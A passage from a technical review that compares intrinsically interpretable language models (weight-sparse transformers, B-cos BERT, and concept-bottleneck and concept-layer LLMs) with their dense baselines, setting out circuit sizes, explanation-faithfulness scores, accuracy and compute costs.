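Counting nodes removes part of the bias. Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the comparison with node counts on three tasks in ordinary English. On two tasks that involve choosing a pronoun, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

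A dense model might also look simpler if measured in different units. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few learned features, because they expect individual neurons to mix unrelated concepts. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feedforward neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of units as those features. This makes neurons a more reasonable unit for measuring the dense baseline. Gao and colleagues also count attention and residual channels, and the finding doesn't settle whether those are suitable units for a dense model.

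Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, use a measure that doesn't depend on circuit size and covers only nonzero weights. They switch off one of these weights, find the tokens whose predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule describing when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, which should recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring it everywhere else should recover at most 25%.

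In a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, 9.6% and 1.5% of the weights, respectively, passed reliably on ten new samples of text. On the text used to write the rules, 21.4% and 13.2% passed, so the sparse model's advantage grew from less than twofold to more than sixfold under the stricter test. However, the two models were not matched by loss, and the test is harder for a dense model to pass because removing any one of its many weights has a small effect that is hard to distinguish from noise. Even in the sparse model, about nine in ten nonzero weights had no reliable explanation.

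### Circuits explained by hand

Gao and colleagues agree that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts.

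The circuit for nested lists provides stronger evidence because it led to a testable prediction. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding tokens, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average so much that the model fails to predict the double bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar capability. The explanation therefore helped predict an error in networks they had not trained to be sparse.

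These circuits are less isolated than they look in their diagrams. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its main components have to the rest of the network. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

They also tested whether the circuits are necessary. Deleting a circuit's nodes while leaving everything else in place severely damaged performance on its task. However, they acknowledge that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of correctness, in which a researcher replaces each activation with others that should be equivalent.

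Drori found more serious problems. One test applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit with over 95% accuracy and only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". In another test, the correct pronoun matched the first of two names, and the examples used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one. A circuit could therefore succeed by predicting the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. Pruning often found that circuit, which fails when both names have the same gender. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have worked differently.

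Drori replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average, which made circuits smaller and perhaps less correct, so the problems may be milder in the original study. Drori attributes the problems to the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. But the 16-fold difference depends on that method. If pruning can assemble a small circuit that the model does not use, part of the difference may reflect how easily pruning finds such circuits in each network. Repeating the comparison with a stricter pruning method would settle this.

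### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate the activations at each layer of one model into those of the other. They then changed one channel in the sparse model, which records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

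Used this way, the sparse model is a post-hoc explainer, like KMEx when its user keeps the original classifier. The bridge keeps the dense model's capability, but its explanations can be only as good as the match between the two models allows.

Scale remains an obstacle for both uses. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still lists this limit.

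### B-cos language models

Starting from a pretrained transformer avoids most of these drawbacks and gives the comparison an obvious baseline. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) replaced the layers of BERT, a 2018 language model, with B-cos layers, removed its bias terms, and fine-tuned it to classify text. The baseline is the same pretrained BERT, fine-tuned in the ordinary way with the same learning rate and number of epochs.

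On IMDB film reviews, the B-cos model's accuracy was 89.9% and the baseline's was 94.1%. Wang and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy on the other two datasets, news topics and hate speech, as about 1%, but elsewhere in the paper the hate speech accuracies are 78.6% and 80.8%, a gap of 2.1 points. Further pretraining on Wikipedia raised the B-cos model's IMDB accuracy to 91.8%, but the baseline did not receive this extra training.

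The main explanation test masks the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The table gives the average fall in percentage points, and a larger fall is better.

| Dataset | Conventional BERT, best post-hoc method | B-cos BERT, best post-hoc method | B-cos BERT, own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
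| IMDB (film reviews) | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

The built-in explanation scores on average 14.6 points higher than the best post-hoc method on the conventional model, but only 8.7 points higher than the best post-hoc method on the B-cos model. About two-fifths of the 14.6-point lead therefore comes from changing the model. DecompX, a strong post-hoc method, has no scores on the B-cos model, so even 8.7 may be too high.

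The training loss matters here, as it did for images. The B-cos model trains with binary cross-entropy and the baseline with conventional cross-entropy. When Wang and colleagues trained the B-cos model on hate speech with the conventional loss, its score fell from 59.7 to 49.2, and its lead over the conventional BERT shrank from 14.8 points to 4.4. Its accuracy rose slightly. Because the test tracks a probability, the higher score with binary cross-entropy may come from the model's calibration as much as from better explanations.

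A second test adapts the grid pointing game to text by joining passages from different classes. The B-cos explanations score highest on news and hate speech, but on film reviews they score 70.3%, below the 71.3% that a Shapley value method scores on the conventional BERT. In a separate study, five annotators rated 50 examples and found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than three post-hoc alternatives. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible.

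These models only classify text. The journal version of *B-Cos LM* adds a first exploration of models that generate it.

### Concept bottleneck language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) puts a layer of named concepts between a pretrained transformer and a sparse linear head. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a second model scores how closely each training text matches each concept. The baseline is RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned without the concept layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

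| Dataset | RoBERTa | Concept model, original scores | Concept model, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| AG News (topics) | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The correction almost eliminates the gap, but it uses the class labels to do so. It sets a concept's training score to zero whenever ChatGPT listed that concept for a different class, so a positive review that complains about prices gets a score of zero for "overpriced". These zeroed scores leak class information in the same way as VLG-CBM's image annotations. The uncorrected model, which trails by up to five points, may be a better guide to how much accuracy the concepts themselves support.

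One experiment suggests that the concepts keep much of their meaning. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews described something as overpriced.

In the human evaluation, participants gave an average rating of 4.12 out of 5 for how well concepts matched the texts that activated them most. The comparison model, another concept model, scored 2.75, but Sun and colleagues had labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset for it because its labelling method was slow. They did not test post-hoc explanations of RoBERTa, so the study can't show whether the concept model's explanations are better than those available for its black-box baseline.

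For text generation, Sun and colleagues built their concept model on Llama3-8B and fine-tuned an ordinary copy as the baseline. A few concepts can't determine every next word, so they added a parallel layer without named concepts. The named concepts therefore explain only part of each prediction. Training discourages the parallel layer from carrying information about the concepts, which makes it easier to steer the output by changing the concepts. Sun and colleagues used the original Llama3-8B to measure the perplexity of the generated text, which is lower for more predictable text. Perplexity was 13.0 for the concept model trained on Yelp and 6.6 for its baseline, but on DBpedia the concept model did slightly better (37.6 compared with 41.5). They consider such differences unimportant because text that lacks fluency can score around 500.

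### Claims of competitive performance at larger scale

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey these designs and many others in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They group the designs by whether they rely on transparent functions, named concepts, separable representations, specialised modules or sparsity. They write that recent models can have an interpretable structure while keeping "competitive task performance", but describe performance in words and do not put the designs and their baselines in a single table.

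"Competitive" can mean very different things. Weight-sparse transformers match dense models in loss by using at least 100 times the compute, whereas B-cos BERT starts from the same weights as its baseline and scores one to four points lower. The survey also counts models as intrinsically interpretable when a side channel bypasses their concepts, but notes that the channel weakens the link between explanation and prediction. According to Gao, Meng and colleagues, researchers have tested most designs only at small or moderate scale and usually judge them by proxies such as sparsity.

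Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, reports an exception. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a concept layer trained together with the language model from the start. They trained models of three sizes in each of two families, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens. Every concept model had a baseline with the same transformer backbone and training text, but only the concept models had labels for the concepts in each passage.

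Average accuracy on five standard tests was nearly the same for each pair. Ismail and colleagues also plotted loss against training compute, estimated as

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and D is the number of training tokens. At equal compute, the concept models had a small, roughly constant disadvantage. This is the comparison that weight-sparse transformers would lose by a wide margin.

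The design makes a small gap likely, however. If h is the backbone's output for a token, the concept layer replaces it with k + u, where k comes from concepts with labels and u from a much larger set of concepts without them. One of the training losses pushes u towards h − k*, where k* is what the correct labels would give. If the model predicts both parts well, then

k + u ≈ k* + (h − k*) = h,

and the head receives almost the same numbers as in an ordinary model. Performance could therefore stay high even if the labelled concepts explained very little of it.

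Ismail and colleagues report that the models detect labelled concepts equally well at every size, and that the labelled and unlabelled parts become more independent as the models grow. They planned to release an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, in early 2026. Switching off its unlabelled concepts and measuring the fall in accuracy would show how much its performance depends on them.
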